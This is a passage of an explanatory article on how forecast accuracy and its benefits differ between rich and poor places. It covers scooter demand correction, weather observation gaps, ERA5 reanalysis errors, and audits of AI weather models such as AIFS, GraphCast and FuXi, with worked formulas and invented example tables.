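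The simplest correction divides recorded trips by the share of time when a scooter was available. In area B of the earlier example, 4 / 0.4 gives the true demand of 10. Paul and colleagues also allowed for walking by assuming that each person takes the nearest scooter within some maximum distance and leaves if there is none. Their algorithm guesses the demand in each grid cell, uses that guess to estimate where the rider on each recorded trip came from, updates the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle.

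The method was tested on simulated data, where the true demand was known. In cells next to busy areas, true demand was 5 people per period. When scooters were available there on only 10 percent of days, the typical error was 0.96 with the method and 1.50 with simple division.

In one part of Providence's South region, where operators regularly missed the target, estimated demand was at least twice the number of recorded trips in over half of the grid cells between noon and 3 pm. Estimated demand was still much lower than in the city's busiest areas. The scarcity of scooters and lower demand therefore each partly explained the low number of trips.

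Paul and colleagues audited the scooter service. They did not use their demand estimates to score a forecast's errors by neighbourhood, although an auditor could do so with the same data. The estimates would be unreliable where scooters were rarely available. If scooters were available 0.5 percent of the time, one recorded trip would imply demand for 200 trips. Paul and colleagues therefore gave no estimate for cells where a person had less than a 1 percent chance of finding a scooter.

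A simpler check is idle time, or how long vehicles stand unused. According to *Spatial Equity of Micromobility Systems* (2022), shared bikes in low-income neighbourhoods of Washington, DC, had relatively short idle times even though residents had poor access to them, which suggests that additional bikes would be used. But the paper predicted that adding vehicles alone would not greatly increase use in minority neighbourhoods, especially of scooters. It also cautions that trips starting in a low-income area may not be made by low-income people. Neither idle times nor Providence's estimates count residents who never look for a vehicle because they can't afford the fare or don't have a smartphone.

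## Weather observations and forecast accuracy in rich and poor countries

Forecasters need instruments to measure current weather and to check their forecasts later, and poor countries have fewer of them. Linsenmeier and Shrader (2023), in *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, found that temperature forecasts are substantially less accurate in low-income countries than in high-income ones. Missing observations and the nature of tropical weather probably each explain part of the gap, but the evidence so far does not show how much.

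### From observations to a forecast

A global forecast starts with an estimate of the current temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point on a three-dimensional grid. Instruments cover only some of those points, so weather centres take a short forecast from a few hours earlier, called the background, and correct it towards the latest observations in a step called data assimilation. A model then calculates how the atmosphere will change from that starting state. Errors in the starting state grow as the forecast extends further ahead.

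Satellites observe the whole globe but provide less information about the air near the ground, which weather stations measure directly. Radiosondes, instruments on weather balloons, measure the air at successive heights, and forecasters also use them to calibrate satellite data. When Russia cut back its balloon launches in 2015, the world had about 800 active radiosonde stations, 111 of them Russian, according to *Global radiosonde network under pressure* from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

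A weather station helps a forecast only if its readings arrive. According to the World Meteorological Organization in *Closing the gap in observations*, many stations in the least developed countries and small island states don't work or report inconsistently, and the density of stations in Africa is far below global standards. A water researcher told Eos in *Building Better Weather Networks* that the situation there has improved a lot, but that the continent is still far from meeting the international reporting standard.

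Spending is one reason for the gap. Our World in Data's *Weather forecasts have become much more accurate* reports that low-income countries spend 15 to 20 times less per person on weather and climate information than high-income countries, although they spend more as a share of their economies.

### Seven days ahead against one day ahead

Linsenmeier and Shrader compared the accuracy of computer temperature forecasts across countries from 1985 onwards. On average, a seven-day forecast in a high-income country was more accurate than a one-day forecast in a low-income country. Forecasts improved steadily over the period, with the largest gains in the 1990s, but the gap between rich and poor countries persisted. The comparison was in the news again in September 2026, when News.at's *Wettervorhersagen in ärmeren Ländern deutlich ungenauer* (2026) reported Goethe University Frankfurt's announcement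 of it.

The meaning of "more accurate" depends on whether the measure allows for how much the temperature normally varies. In much of the tropics, one day is about as warm as the next, so even a poor forecast may be wrong by only a degree or two. Forecasters often adjust for this by calculating a skill score:

skill = 1 − (RMSE of the forecast / RMSE of always predicting the seasonal normal)²

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than the seasonal normal scores 0. The table shows two invented cities.

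| City | RMSE of the seasonal normal | RMSE of the forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-latitude | 5.0°C | 2.0°C | 0.84 |
| Tropical | 1.5°C | 1.5°C | 0 |

The tropical city's forecast has the smaller error in degrees but is useless, so which city has the better forecast depends on the measure. When people quote the seven-day comparison without its measure, readers cannot tell how many degrees wrong the forecasts are or how much they improve on a guess.

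The gap can also look larger or smaller in days than in other units. According to his Columbia SIPA faculty profile, Jeffrey Shrader puts forecasts in low-income countries about 20 years behind those in high-income ones. Britain's Met Office reports that it gained three days of lead time in 30 years. At that pace, a six-day gap would equal 60 years of progress. Both the six-day and the 20-year figures can be right if the accuracy of temperature forecasts in rich countries falls only slowly between the first day and the seventh, because a moderate difference in accuracy then corresponds to many days of lead time.

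Linsenmeier and Shrader also found fewer land stations and radiosondes in poorer countries, and even greater inequality when they accounted for how often the stations report. In a hypothetical example, a rich country has 100 stations that send 95 percent of their scheduled reports, and a poor country of the same size has 10 that send 40 percent. The rich country has ten times as many stations but supplies about 24 times as many reports.

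The forecasts people receive may differ more between rich and poor countries than the computer forecasts behind them do. In the United States, forecasters refine global forecasts with detailed regional models and statistical corrections. Some agencies in West Africa and the Pacific rely on unrefined ECMWF forecasts and publish only for very short lead times, according to *Aardvark weather* (2024).

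### Missing stations or harder weather

The 2023 version of Linsenmeier and Shrader's paper concluded that remedying the differences in infrastructure "would help close the forecast accuracy gap". The revised *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* changed this to "could help reduce the gap" and added that weather is inherently harder to predict in some regions than in others. The more cautious wording is right because, although the paper showed that poor countries have both worse forecasts and fewer instruments, many of these countries are also in the tropics, so comparing countries by income partly compares them by latitude.

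*Mid-Latitude Versus Tropical Scales of Predictability and Their Implications for Forecasting* (Keane, Parker and colleagues, 2025) explains how latitude affects forecasting. Outside the tropics, the Earth's rotation organises weather into systems thousands of kilometres wide, which models can forecast for a week or more. Near the equator this effect is weak, and storms tens of kilometres wide develop within hours.

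To measure the difference, they scored rainfall forecasts from five systems for a region covering most of tropical Africa and for one covering most of Europe. They used the fractions skill score:

score = 1 − Σ(F − O)² / Σ(F² + O²)

F is the share of a neighbourhood where the forecast has rain above a threshold, and O is the share where such rain fell. The threshold depends on the local climate. If the forecast puts a storm in one grid square and it hits the next, the score is 0 when each square is its own neighbourhood and 1 when one neighbourhood contains both. The score therefore shows the scale at which a forecast becomes useful.

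Forecasts were more accurate in Europe at short lead times and small scales, and in Africa at long lead times and large scales. The switch came at about five to seven days. Slow changes in ocean temperature, which influence tropical rainfall for weeks, could produce such a switch, but a shortage of observations alone would not obviously do so.

Two earlier findings that Keane and colleagues cite also suggest that differences in observations don't fully explain the gap in forecast accuracy. Forecasts for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics are worse in summer, when small storms are more common, even though the instruments and national incomes are the same all year. When a research campaign added observations in West Africa, they improved the starting state of ECMWF's forecast, but the benefit to the forecast disappeared after 24 hours.

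The switch also appeared in two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, and Keane and colleagues take this as a sign that it is a property of the atmosphere. But both models learned from a record that is less reliable where observations are sparse, which weakens this evidence. The study also concerns rainfall, so it can't show how much of Linsenmeier and Shrader's temperature-forecast gap is unavoidable. Keane and colleagues also consider the lack of observations "almost certainly a contributing factor".

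Experiments at ECMWF support that view. Researchers added simulated observations from poorly covered regions, including parts of Africa and the Pacific, to the operational forecasting system. WMO's *Closing data gaps improves global forecasts* reports that the more observations they added, the more the forecast's uncertainty fell, particularly over land. But lower uncertainty in a simulation does not necessarily mean smaller errors in real forecasts. Comparing rich and poor countries within the tropics would be a more direct test.

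### The record that AI models learn from

A reanalysis is a gap-free reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The most widely used is ECMWF's ERA5, which has hourly values from 1950 onwards on a 31 km grid. ECMWF produced it by running one version of its assimilation system over the whole period, using about 750,000 observations a day in 1979 and 24 million in 2019.

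ERA5 has a value for every place and hour, including places without instruments, which makes it convenient for training AI models to predict the next state of the atmosphere from earlier ones. Dense observations keep the reconstruction close to the real weather, but where observations are few, ERA5 depends more on its physical model's background forecast. Even in well-observed places, its rainfall comes largely from the model's physics, so an AI model that learns rainfall from ERA5 is partly learning to reproduce the physical model's output.

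*WeatherReal* (2024), a dataset of station readings, shows that ERA5 often matches the readings more closely where stations are dense, such as in western Europe and the eastern United States. ERA5 probably already used many of those readings, which would explain some of the agreement. The comparison also can't measure ERA5's error in places without a station.

*The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of regional errors from other studies. Rainfall in the ERA5 reanalysis agrees less well with observations in tropical regions, including Central Africa, South America and Southeast Asia. In the Amazon, ERA5 uses fixed land-use maps that miss deforestation, and it underestimates climate trends measured at ground stations. Reanalyses also show a drying trend in the southern and central Amazon that is absent from observational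 records.

Regional errors also occur in rich countries. *WeatherReal* found clusters of stations in the western United States where ERA5 was too warm or too cold, and these errors were closely related to elevation. Mountains are difficult for a model with a 31 km grid in any country, so an auditor should not attribute every regional error to a lack of stations.

### Noon temperatures recorded at nine in the morning

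An error in Ethiopia shows how sparse observations can corrupt the temperature record. In *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*, Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) set out to study mistakes made by GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, by comparing its six-hour forecasts with ERA5 for 2014 to 2016. On about 7 percent of mornings, GraphCast appeared to be up to 5°C too cold over an area of the Ethiopian highlands roughly 1,000 km across.

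The mistake was in ERA5. On those mornings its temperatures near the ground jumped, but its temperatures higher up did not, and ECMWF's own short forecasts showed no jump either. An auditor who treated ERA5 as the truth would have counted the model's correct forecasts as errors.

The cause was the timing of reports from a group of Ethiopian stations, which often missed the 9 am reading and reported at noon instead. When a reading is missing, ERA5's procedure for surface temperature uses the nearest one within three hours, with later readings taking priority over earlier ones. It therefore compared noon temperatures with a background forecast for 9 am. A quality check rejects readings that differ from the background by more than 7.5°C, and it usually removed the noon readings. On days when the morning warmed less than usual, the noon readings passed the check and raised ERA5's 9 am temperature.

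More stations reporting on time would have diluted the error. ERA5's procedure assumes a typical error of 1.5°C in the background and 2°C in an observation. If n stations stood in the same spot, the standard formula for combining them with the background would give

correction = 2.25 × (sum of the stations' differences from the background) / (2.25n + 4)

where 2.25 and 4 are the squares of the two assumed errors. The table applies this to late readings that are 7°C too warm, with all other stations agreeing with the background.

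| Stations | Late stations | False warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5°C |
| 4 | 4 | 4.8°C |
| 4 | 1 | 1.2°C |
| 20 | 1 | 0.3°C |

Real stations are spread out and their influence falls with distance, but the same principle applies. ERA5 typically had only 20 to 30 observations for an area of about 700 by 700 km, and the late stations were close together, so their effects reinforced each other.

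The problem affected 8 percent of mornings in 1980 but only 0.5 percent in 2000, so the 7 percent figure that Christensen and colleagues apply to the whole record does not fit every year. ERA5 includes an estimate of its own uncertainty, but the estimate was only slightly higher when errors were large. On the 10 percent of dates with the largest errors at Addis Ababa, the estimated uncertainty was 0.51°C, compared with about 0.45°C on other dates, while the actual error was around 3°C. WeatherBench, a popular AI weather benchmark, omits this estimate.

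GraphCast mostly did not reproduce the false readings, although it had trained on them. When Christensen and colleagues excluded the affected mornings, its 9 am forecasts for the region were 0.14°C too warm on average. This warm bias was larger than in almost 99 percent of land areas of similar size, but forecasts for many other areas were too cold by as much. When GraphCast started from a falsely warm morning, its forecast for six hours later was 0.15°C too cold, compared with 0.045°C from other mornings. Errors in training data therefore do not always appear at full size in a model's forecasts. This error was intermittent and inconsistent with the temperatures of the air above, so GraphCast may have been less likely to learn it than a permanent error.

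### Bias at input, process and output

Mozaffari and colleagues argue that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries at three stages: input (the choice of problem and data), process (training and testing) and output (the forecasts and their use). Their own evidence consists of lists of models, benchmarks and computing centres, and they otherwise rely on argument and other researchers' findings.

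The evidence is strongest for the input stage. All 12 AI weather and climate models on the list used ERA5 in training, and eight of the 13 benchmark datasets include it. A model can therefore learn an error from ERA5 and then score well for reproducing it, much as a forecast for District B could match incomplete disease records. The list does not show how often this happens or how much it affects forecasts.

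For the process stage, Mozaffari and colleagues list a selection of 22 computing systems for weather and climate research. Two are in India, but none is in Africa or South America. Their figures suggest that an organisation can develop a leading model without an exascale computer, the largest kind in the world, although they claim otherwise. GraphCast trained for four weeks on 32 specialised chips and Microsoft's Aurora for two and a half weeks on 32, far less than an exascale computer, although one version of Nvidia's FourCastNet used up to 1,024. Running a finished model takes even less computing. GraphCast needs less than a minute on one chip for a ten-day forecast, so a weather service with little money could run it even if it could not afford to train its own model.

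ERA5 has values for every grid square, whether or not there is a station nearby. A model that trains on it therefore has as much data for poorly observed regions as for others, though the data is of lower quality. This weakens the claim by Mozaffari and colleagues that training neglects places with few observations because data-dense regions dominate the average error. They themselves complain elsewhere that training treats remote oceans and cities as equivalent. Training could still favour regions where the weather varies more, because errors there tend to be larger and reducing them improves the average most.

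For the output stage, Mozaffari and colleagues cite the seven-day comparison and an audit in which wealthier regions gained more from ECMWF's AI model. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) offers software that reveals such differences by scoring forecasts separately by country and income. Mozaffari and colleagues also argue that there is almost no rigorous evidence that AI-based warning systems improve outcomes such as health, and that a forecast is of little use to people who can't act on it.

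Farming is a partial exception. The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) reports randomised trials in which farmers changed their plans in response to accurate forecasts, with benefits of up to $141 per farmer. In 2025, India sent AI-based forecasts to 38 million farmers for less than half a US cent each. The forecasts correctly predicted a pause in the monsoon's advance that the farmers had not heard about from any other forecast. Poor countries can benefit from AI forecasts, but they need a way to reach people and advice those people can use.

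### Forecasting from satellites alone

Poor countries might get better forecasts without new weather stations if satellites could replace ground instruments. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *FuXi Weather*, built an AI system that estimates the state of the atmosphere from three weather satellites and from navigation signals that bend as they pass through the air. It uses no surface observations as inputs. They tested its ten-day forecasts from July 2023 to June 2024 against HRES, ECMWF's main high-resolution forecast.

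In central Africa, FuXi Weather was more accurate than HRES at almost all lead times for surface temperature, sea-level pressure and wind at a height of about 1.5 km. Sun and colleagues count a forecast as skilful if its departures from normal have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual departures. FuXi Weather met this standard for all ten days, and HRES for only about two. FuXi Weather also did better in other places with few ground observations, such as the tropical oceans and South America. It used far fewer observations than HRES, so its much better results in central Africa show that poor forecasts there are avoidable.

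The comparison has a serious weakness, however, because Sun and colleagues scored FuXi Weather against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's own estimate of the starting state on each date. This favoured HRES at the shortest lead times, since its forecasts begin from that estimate. But FuXi Weather was trained to reproduce ERA5, which has few observations to correct it in central Africa, so some of the system's success there may come from matching ERA5's errors. Readings from African stations and balloons that neither system had used would provide a fairer test.

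FuXi Weather also still needs stations. It does not use surface observations to make forecasts, but it was trained on ERA5, which includes them. It was less competitive with HRES where ground observations are dense, which suggests that these observations add information that its satellite data lack. Globally, FuXi Weather became more accurate than HRES after 2 to 3.25 days for humidity and after about eight days for geopotential height, a measure of the large-scale pressure pattern. Aardvark Weather, another AI system that works from raw observations, is less accurate than HRES, according to Sun and colleagues.

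## AI weather models: who gains from better forecasts

AI models now often beat physical models in global average scores, but an average can improve while some countries gain little. Three audits from 2025 looked for such differences and seem to disagree. One found the largest errors in rich countries. Another found that an AI model improved forecasts most in rich and densely populated areas. The third found that terrain and sea mattered more than wealth. Much of the disagreement comes from how each audit measured errors and improvements.

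Two of the audits concern AIFS, the AI model that ECMWF has run operationally since February 2025. They compare it with ECMWF's physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which also produces the HRES forecast.

### Errors by country and income

SAFE, the software by Masi and Balestriero, divides a global grid in four ways: into 231 countries and other territories, 23 subregions, four World Bank income groups, and land or water. They used it to score six AI models: GraphCast, FuXi, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Spherical CNN, a model by Ryan Keisler, and NeuralGCM, which combines AI with a physical solver. The forecasts started every 12 hours in 2020, ran up to ten days ahead, and covered temperature at a height of about 1.5 km and geopotential at about 5.5 km. They scored the forecasts against ERA5, which all six models had also trained on, though not for 2020.

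The grid cells span 1.5 degrees of latitude and longitude, so they get narrower towards the poles. Counting all cells equally would give high latitudes too much influence. SAFE therefore weights each squared error by the cell's area, w:

RMSE = √[Σw(forecast − outcome)² / Σw]

A grid cell at 60 degrees north has about half the area of one at the equator. If the error is 2°C in the northern cell and 1°C in the equatorial one, the RMSE is 1.58°C unweighted and 1.41°C weighted by area.

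Scores are weighted by area rather than population, so northern Canada affects the score for high-income countries far more than Japan does. A cell that touches several countries also counts in full for each of them, so a small country's score partly reflects its neighbours' weather. Masi and Balestriero accepted this because small countries would otherwise disappear from the results.

They summarise the differences between groups using the gap between the largest and smallest group RMSE and the variance of the RMSE across groups. The table shows two invented models, with errors in °C.

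| Model | Low income | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | High income | Largest gap | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The gap is the same for both models, but the variance is larger for B because two groups have large errors instead of one. Neither measure shows which groups those are or how large the errors are overall.

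The next table shows the largest gaps for temperature, in °C.

| Lead time | Income groups: GraphCast | Income groups: NeuralGCM | Income groups: FuXi | Countries: GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 3 days | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| 5 days | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.67 |
| 7 days | 1.37 | 1.31 | 1.16 | 2.86 |
| 10 days | 2.06 | 2.07 | 1.60 | 4.51 |

The gaps grew rapidly after about three days, and removing countries with unusual errors did not change that pattern. From about a week ahead, FuXi had the smallest gaps between countries, subregions and income groups.

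The direction of the disparity also changed with lead time. At 12 hours, four of the six models did worst in low-income countries, apart from a negligible exception for NeuralGCM's geopotential forecasts. The differences were small; NeuralGCM's geopotential error, for example, was about 6 percent larger in its worst income group than in its best. By 48 hours, errors rose with national income in every model, for both temperature and geopotential.

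A small gap in accuracy can be misleading when its direction changes over the forecast period. GraphCast's temperature errors were 0.11°C smaller over land than over water at three days, but 0.12°C larger at ten. The gap was almost zero at seven days because it was changing direction. Masi and Balestriero also question whether equal errors are the right goal. Pangu-Weather was always more accurate over land than over water, which they consider desirable because people live on land.

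### Testing the disadvantage of rich countries

SAFE finds that errors rise with income, while other evidence indicates that poor countries get less accurate forecasts. These results may differ because SAFE does not adjust its RMSE for local variability, which is higher outside the tropics, where many rich countries lie.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecast has no average bias, and its departures from the seasonal normal vary as much as the real ones, with standard deviation σ. If the two sets of departures have a correlation of r, then

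RMSE = σ√[2(1 − r)]

The table applies the formula to two invented countries, a rich one outside the tropics where σ is 5°C and a poor one in the tropics where σ is 1.5°C.

| Lead time | Correlation, rich | Correlation, poor | RMSE, rich | RMSE, poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.22°C | 0.37°C |
| 3 days | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.41°C | 0.95°C |
| 7 days | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4.47°C | 1.64°C |

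The poor country's forecast follows the real weather less closely at every lead time, yet by three days its RMSE is smaller. SAFE found the same reversal, so its results are compatible with poor countries having less useful forecasts at every lead time.

The published gaps also fit this explanation. As r falls to zero, the RMSE approaches a ceiling of 1.41σ, which depends on the local weather and not on the model. The gap between income groups should therefore grow more slowly at longer lead times and end up similar across models. GraphCast's temperature gap grew by 0.69°C between days five and seven but by only 0.42°C between days eight and ten. The models' gaps ranged from 0.18 to 0.35°C at three days, and five of the six models had gaps between 2.00 and 2.12°C at ten days.

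FuXi was the exception, at 1.60°C. A forecast that always predicts the seasonal normal has an RMSE of σ, not 1.41σ, so FuXi's gap could be smaller because its long-range forecasts stay closer to normal. In that case, part of its advantage in fairness would come from cautious forecasts.

Local variability therefore probably explains most of rich countries' apparent disadvantage. To settle the question, an auditor could compare the groups' skill scores, which adjust for this variability, or their anomaly correlation coefficients (r in the formula). Masi and Balestriero describe this coefficient as the only common measure that does not depend on scale, but they emphasised RMSE because it resembles what the models minimise in training.

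Part of the reversal may still be real, because Keane and colleagues' climate-adjusted rainfall scores also switched to favour tropical Africa, though only after five to seven days.

### Does AIFS improve forecasts equally often?

*Whose weather is it?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2025) examines whether the benefits of AI forecasts are fairly distributed. It compares AIFS with HRES at each point on a global grid, using ERA5 as the truth, and counts a forecast as improved if AIFS has the lower RMSE. Because both forecasts are for the same weather at the same place, large temperature swings alone cannot make a region look badly served.

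Olivetti and Messori set two criteria. Group fairness requires AIFS to improve the same share of grid points in each income group:

share improved, high income = share improved, low income

Statistical independence requires that the probability of a forecast improving not depend on income or population density after the auditor controls for other factors, such as latitude, longitude and elevation.

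A model can meet the second criterion and fail the first. In a hypothetical example, AIFS improves forecasts at 90 percent of points outside the tropics and 60 percent of points within them, regardless of income. If 80 percent of rich points are outside the tropics and 80 percent of poor points are within them, AIFS improves forecasts at 84 percent of rich points and 66 percent of poor ones. Latitude explains the whole difference, but people in poor countries still benefit less often. The first criterion is therefore better for identifying who benefits, and the second is better for explaining why.

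To test the second criterion, Olivetti and Messori used logistic regression, a standard method for modelling a yes-or-no outcome. If p is the probability that AIFS improves the forecast at a point, the model has the form

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + β₁ × GDP + β₂ × population density + controls

GDP and population density were measured in standard deviations, and their effects were estimated separately for each lead time and type of forecast. The forecasts covered temperature near the ground, wind speed, and extremes of heat, cold and wind.

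Raising GDP by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of improvement by exp(β₁). Suppose this factor is 1.25. If AIFS improves 80 percent of points with average GDP, the odds there are 4 to 1. At points with GDP one standard deviation higher, the odds are 5 to 1, so 83 percent improve. If the share at average GDP were 50 percent instead, the same factor would raise it to 56 percent. The odds factor is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of points that improve at average GDP.

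AIFS was better than HRES in most regions and for most groups, but it did not fully meet either criterion. On average, it worked best in densely populated, high-income areas. The inequality was therefore mostly in how likely places were to gain, rather than between places that gained and places that lost.

Mozaffari and colleagues summarise the result as "greater improvements" in wealthier and more densely populated regions. But the two criteria measure how often forecasts improved, not by how much, so a 0.01°C reduction in error counts the same as a 1°C reduction. Neighbouring points also tend to have similar errors, so the number of grid points overstates the amount of independent evidence, as the repeated county rows did in the Hub audit.

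Olivetti and Messori argue that disparities in AI models, unlike those in physical models, often come from "passive design decisions", such as how training weights different errors. Developers can change these decisions, and Olivetti and Messori suggest giving disadvantaged points more weight or adding a penalty for uneven performance. Experience with DemOpts shows that such a penalty can make errors more equal by making everyone's forecasts worse, so developers would also have to check each group's errors.

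### ECMWF's count of grid points

The work by Olivetti and Messori prompted a check at ECMWF. Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti (2025), in *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?*, compared near-ground temperature forecasts from AIFS and the IFS for summer 2025. They calculated each model's RMSE over the season at every grid point outside the tropics, then counted the points where AIFS had the lower value in the northern and southern hemispheres separately.

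The researchers then repeated the count with four masks, which select only certain points:

- land, where land covers more than half the cell
- flat areas, defined as those below 500 metres
- high GDP, where the logarithm of GDP per person is above 9, or about $8,100 a year adjusted for local prices
- urban areas, where towns cover more than 5 percent of the cell

For each mask they calculated a factor:

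m = share of masked points where AIFS is better / share of all points where AIFS is better

If m is above 1, AIFS beats the IFS more often in the selected areas than in the region as a whole. The table shows an invented region with 1,000 grid points.

| Points | Number | AIFS better | Share | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 1.00 |
| Sea | 700 | 520 | 74% | 1.06 |
| Land | 300 | 180 | 60% | 0.86 |
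| High-GDP land | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0.86 |
| Other land | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.86 |

Income makes no difference in this example, but the factor for high-GDP areas is still well below 1 because those areas are on land, where AIFS wins less often than at sea. To isolate the effect of income, an auditor should compare rich land with other land, preferably at a similar elevation and latitude.

In the real results, AIFS was better than the IFS at more than half of the points in both hemispheres. Terrain had the clearest effect in the northern hemisphere, where AIFS did better relative to the IFS in low-lying areas. In the southern hemisphere, the division between land and sea mattered more. The signals for GDP and urban areas were weaker and seemed to follow the results for land in general.

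The high-GDP factor was the lowest of the four in the northern hemisphere. It is a poor measure of the effect of wealth because it compares rich areas with all points, including the sea. Taken at face value, it means AIFS was less likely to help rich areas than the region as a whole, which is the opposite of what Olivetti and Messori found.

The factor m is also hard to compare across lead times. No share can exceed 100 percent, so m can't exceed 1.25 when AIFS wins at 80 percent of all points, but it can reach 2 when AIFS wins at 50 percent. Differences in percentage points would avoid this problem.

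Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggest that AIFS may do better in low-lying areas because more observations come from there. They plan to add a mask for observation density, which would test a likely cause of unequal forecasts more directly than income does. They also call for more days of data, because rich and urban areas make up a small part of the grid.

AIFS's inputs included terrain and the division between land and sea, but not GDP or towns. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues point out that disparities can arise even for characteristics that are not among a model's inputs, because these are associated with others that are. Omitting income from a weather model's inputs therefore does not guarantee equal performance, just as omitting race did not make the crime and medical cost forecasts fair.

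### Why the audits disagree

| | SAFE | Olivetti and Messori | ECMWF check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditors measured | Size of error | Whether AIFS beat HRES | Whether AIFS beat the IFS |
| Reference truth | ERA5 | ERA5 | Operational IFS analysis |
| Area | World | World | Outside the tropics |
| Forecasts | Temperature and geopotential higher up | Near-ground temperature, wind and extremes | Near-ground temperature |
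| Result for wealth | Larger errors in rich countries from 48 hours | More frequent gains in rich areas | Weak effect |

Who benefits most from better forecasts can depend on the measure used. Suppose a new model reduces the error from 4.0 to 3.6°C in a rich country and from 2.0 to 1.9°C in a poor one. The rich country still has the larger error, as in SAFE, but it also has the larger improvement, both in degrees and as a percentage. If an auditor only counts the places where the forecast improved, the two countries are equal.

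This explains how SAFE can differ from the other two audits, but not why those two differ, since both counted improvements. The ECMWF check left out the tropics, where many low-income countries are, and covered only one season and one type of forecast. Its high-GDP mask also included many middle-income areas. Olivetti and Messori controlled for geography in their regression, while the ECMWF check applied one mask at a time. Any of these differences could have changed the result.

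The reference truth also differed. The ECMWF check used an analysis, the weather centre's own estimate of the starting state. This favours the IFS at short lead times, as it favoured HRES in the comparison with FuXi Weather. *AIFS* (2024), ECMWF's description of an early version of the model, reports that AIFS generally scored worse than the IFS against the analysis in one-day forecasts. For temperature at about 16 km in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, AIFS had larger errors than the IFS against the analysis but smaller ones against weather balloons. The choice of truth reversed the ranking in a region with relatively many observations, and the distortion could be larger where observations are sparse.

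Results for one lead time or region may not apply to another. Slides from a seminar at ELLIIT, a Swedish research network, summarise earlier work by Olivetti and Messori on extreme weather. Compared with HRES, the AI models in that study did best in the tropics and one to three days ahead, and worse at higher latitudes and seven to ten days ahead. This suggests that poor tropical countries might gain more than rich ones, but the study covered extreme weather and earlier AI models.

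Vague forecasts can also lower a model's RMSE. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for the storm that did not happen there and once for missing the real one. A blurred forecast can avoid much of this double penalty. In the formula above, when a forecast has no correlation with the real weather, replacing it with the seasonal normal cuts the RMSE by 29 percent without adding any information about the coming days. *AIFS* reports that the model's forecasts varied somewhat less than those of the IFS. Some of its advantage over the IFS at long lead times may therefore come from blurring, which would be of little use to someone who needs a storm warning.

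To resolve the disagreement, an auditor would have to apply both methods to the same forecasts, including those for the tropics, and report the size and direction of each change. For now, the evidence that AIFS improved forecasts in most places is much stronger than the evidence that it favours rich places.

### Scoring forecasts at weather stations

All three audits used a reanalysis or an analysis as the truth, so they could miss errors that the models had learned from such data. Station readings are a more independent check.

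*MAUSAM* (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025) scored seven AI models, including AIFS and GraphCast, at 458 weather stations in India. For temperature and wind near the ground in 2022, average absolute errors were 15 to 45 percent larger when measured against the stations than against ERA5. At 15 days, they were about twice as large.

The models generally agreed best with the data they were trained on. Most had their smallest errors against ERA5, but Microsoft's Aurora, which was trained on many datasets, including HRES, agreed best with HRES. GraphCast also agreed best with HRES for forecasts beyond one day, probably because its developers had trained it further on HRES data.

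Some of the extra error at stations arises because a station measures the weather at one point, while a model predicts an average for a cell that may be 30 km wide. Suppose a forecast has an RMSE of 1.5°C for the cell, and the station differs from the cell average by 1°C (RMS), independently of the forecast error. The RMSE at the station is then √(1.5² + 1²) = 1.8°C, which is 20 percent larger even though the forecast for the cell is the same. If the cell error grows to 4°C, the same mismatch adds only 3 percent. In India the relative difference grew with lead time, so a constant mismatch cannot be the whole explanation.

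GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast, another Google model, predicted rainfall amounts with a distribution close to ERA5's. Compared with rain gauges in 2024, however, the models predicted too much light rain and too little moderate and heavy rain. An audit against ERA5 could have missed this, even though heavy monsoon rain is what people most need warnings of. Gupta and colleagues caution that gauges can under-record rain, for example in strong winds, so part of the models' overall excess of rain may be due to gauge error.

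Scoring forecasts at weather stations can also change which model looks best. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) compared wind forecasts from AIFS and the IFS at 9,246 stations between September and November 2025. Each system issued 50 forecasts at a time to show the range of possible outcomes. Kocsis and Baran scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantiles.

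The IFS was better at every lead time, and AIFS's score was about 4 percent worse. ECMWF's own earlier comparison had found AIFS better in the tropics and in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, but in those regions too the IFS was better at more stations than AIFS. The two comparisons covered different periods and probably different sets of stations, so the choice of data to check the forecasts against may not be the only reason the results conflict. The IFS also has a finer grid, with points about 9 km apart compared with 30 km for AIFS, which helps it represent local wind.

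Both systems did worse than a simple forecast based on the 50 most recent readings at each station. Kocsis and Baran then corrected the forecasts statistically, using the previous 60 days of forecasts and readings. Both systems improved greatly, and the difference between them almost disappeared. With the correction method that worked better at short lead times, the IFS's advantage was statistically significant only up to day four and at day 15.

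This correction requires local station data. A country with a good station network can remove much of the error from either system, but a place without a station must use the raw forecast or a correction from elsewhere. An audit of raw forecasts may therefore understate the difference between the forecasts that people in rich and poor countries receive.

Kocsis and Baran found no clear geographical pattern in which system was better, but their data may not represent the places with the poorest observations. They began with 16,367 stations and excluded the 44 percent that were missing data on more than 5 percent of dates. This rule is sensible for fitting a statistical correction, but stations in the least developed countries often report irregularly, so it probably excluded a larger share of stations there.

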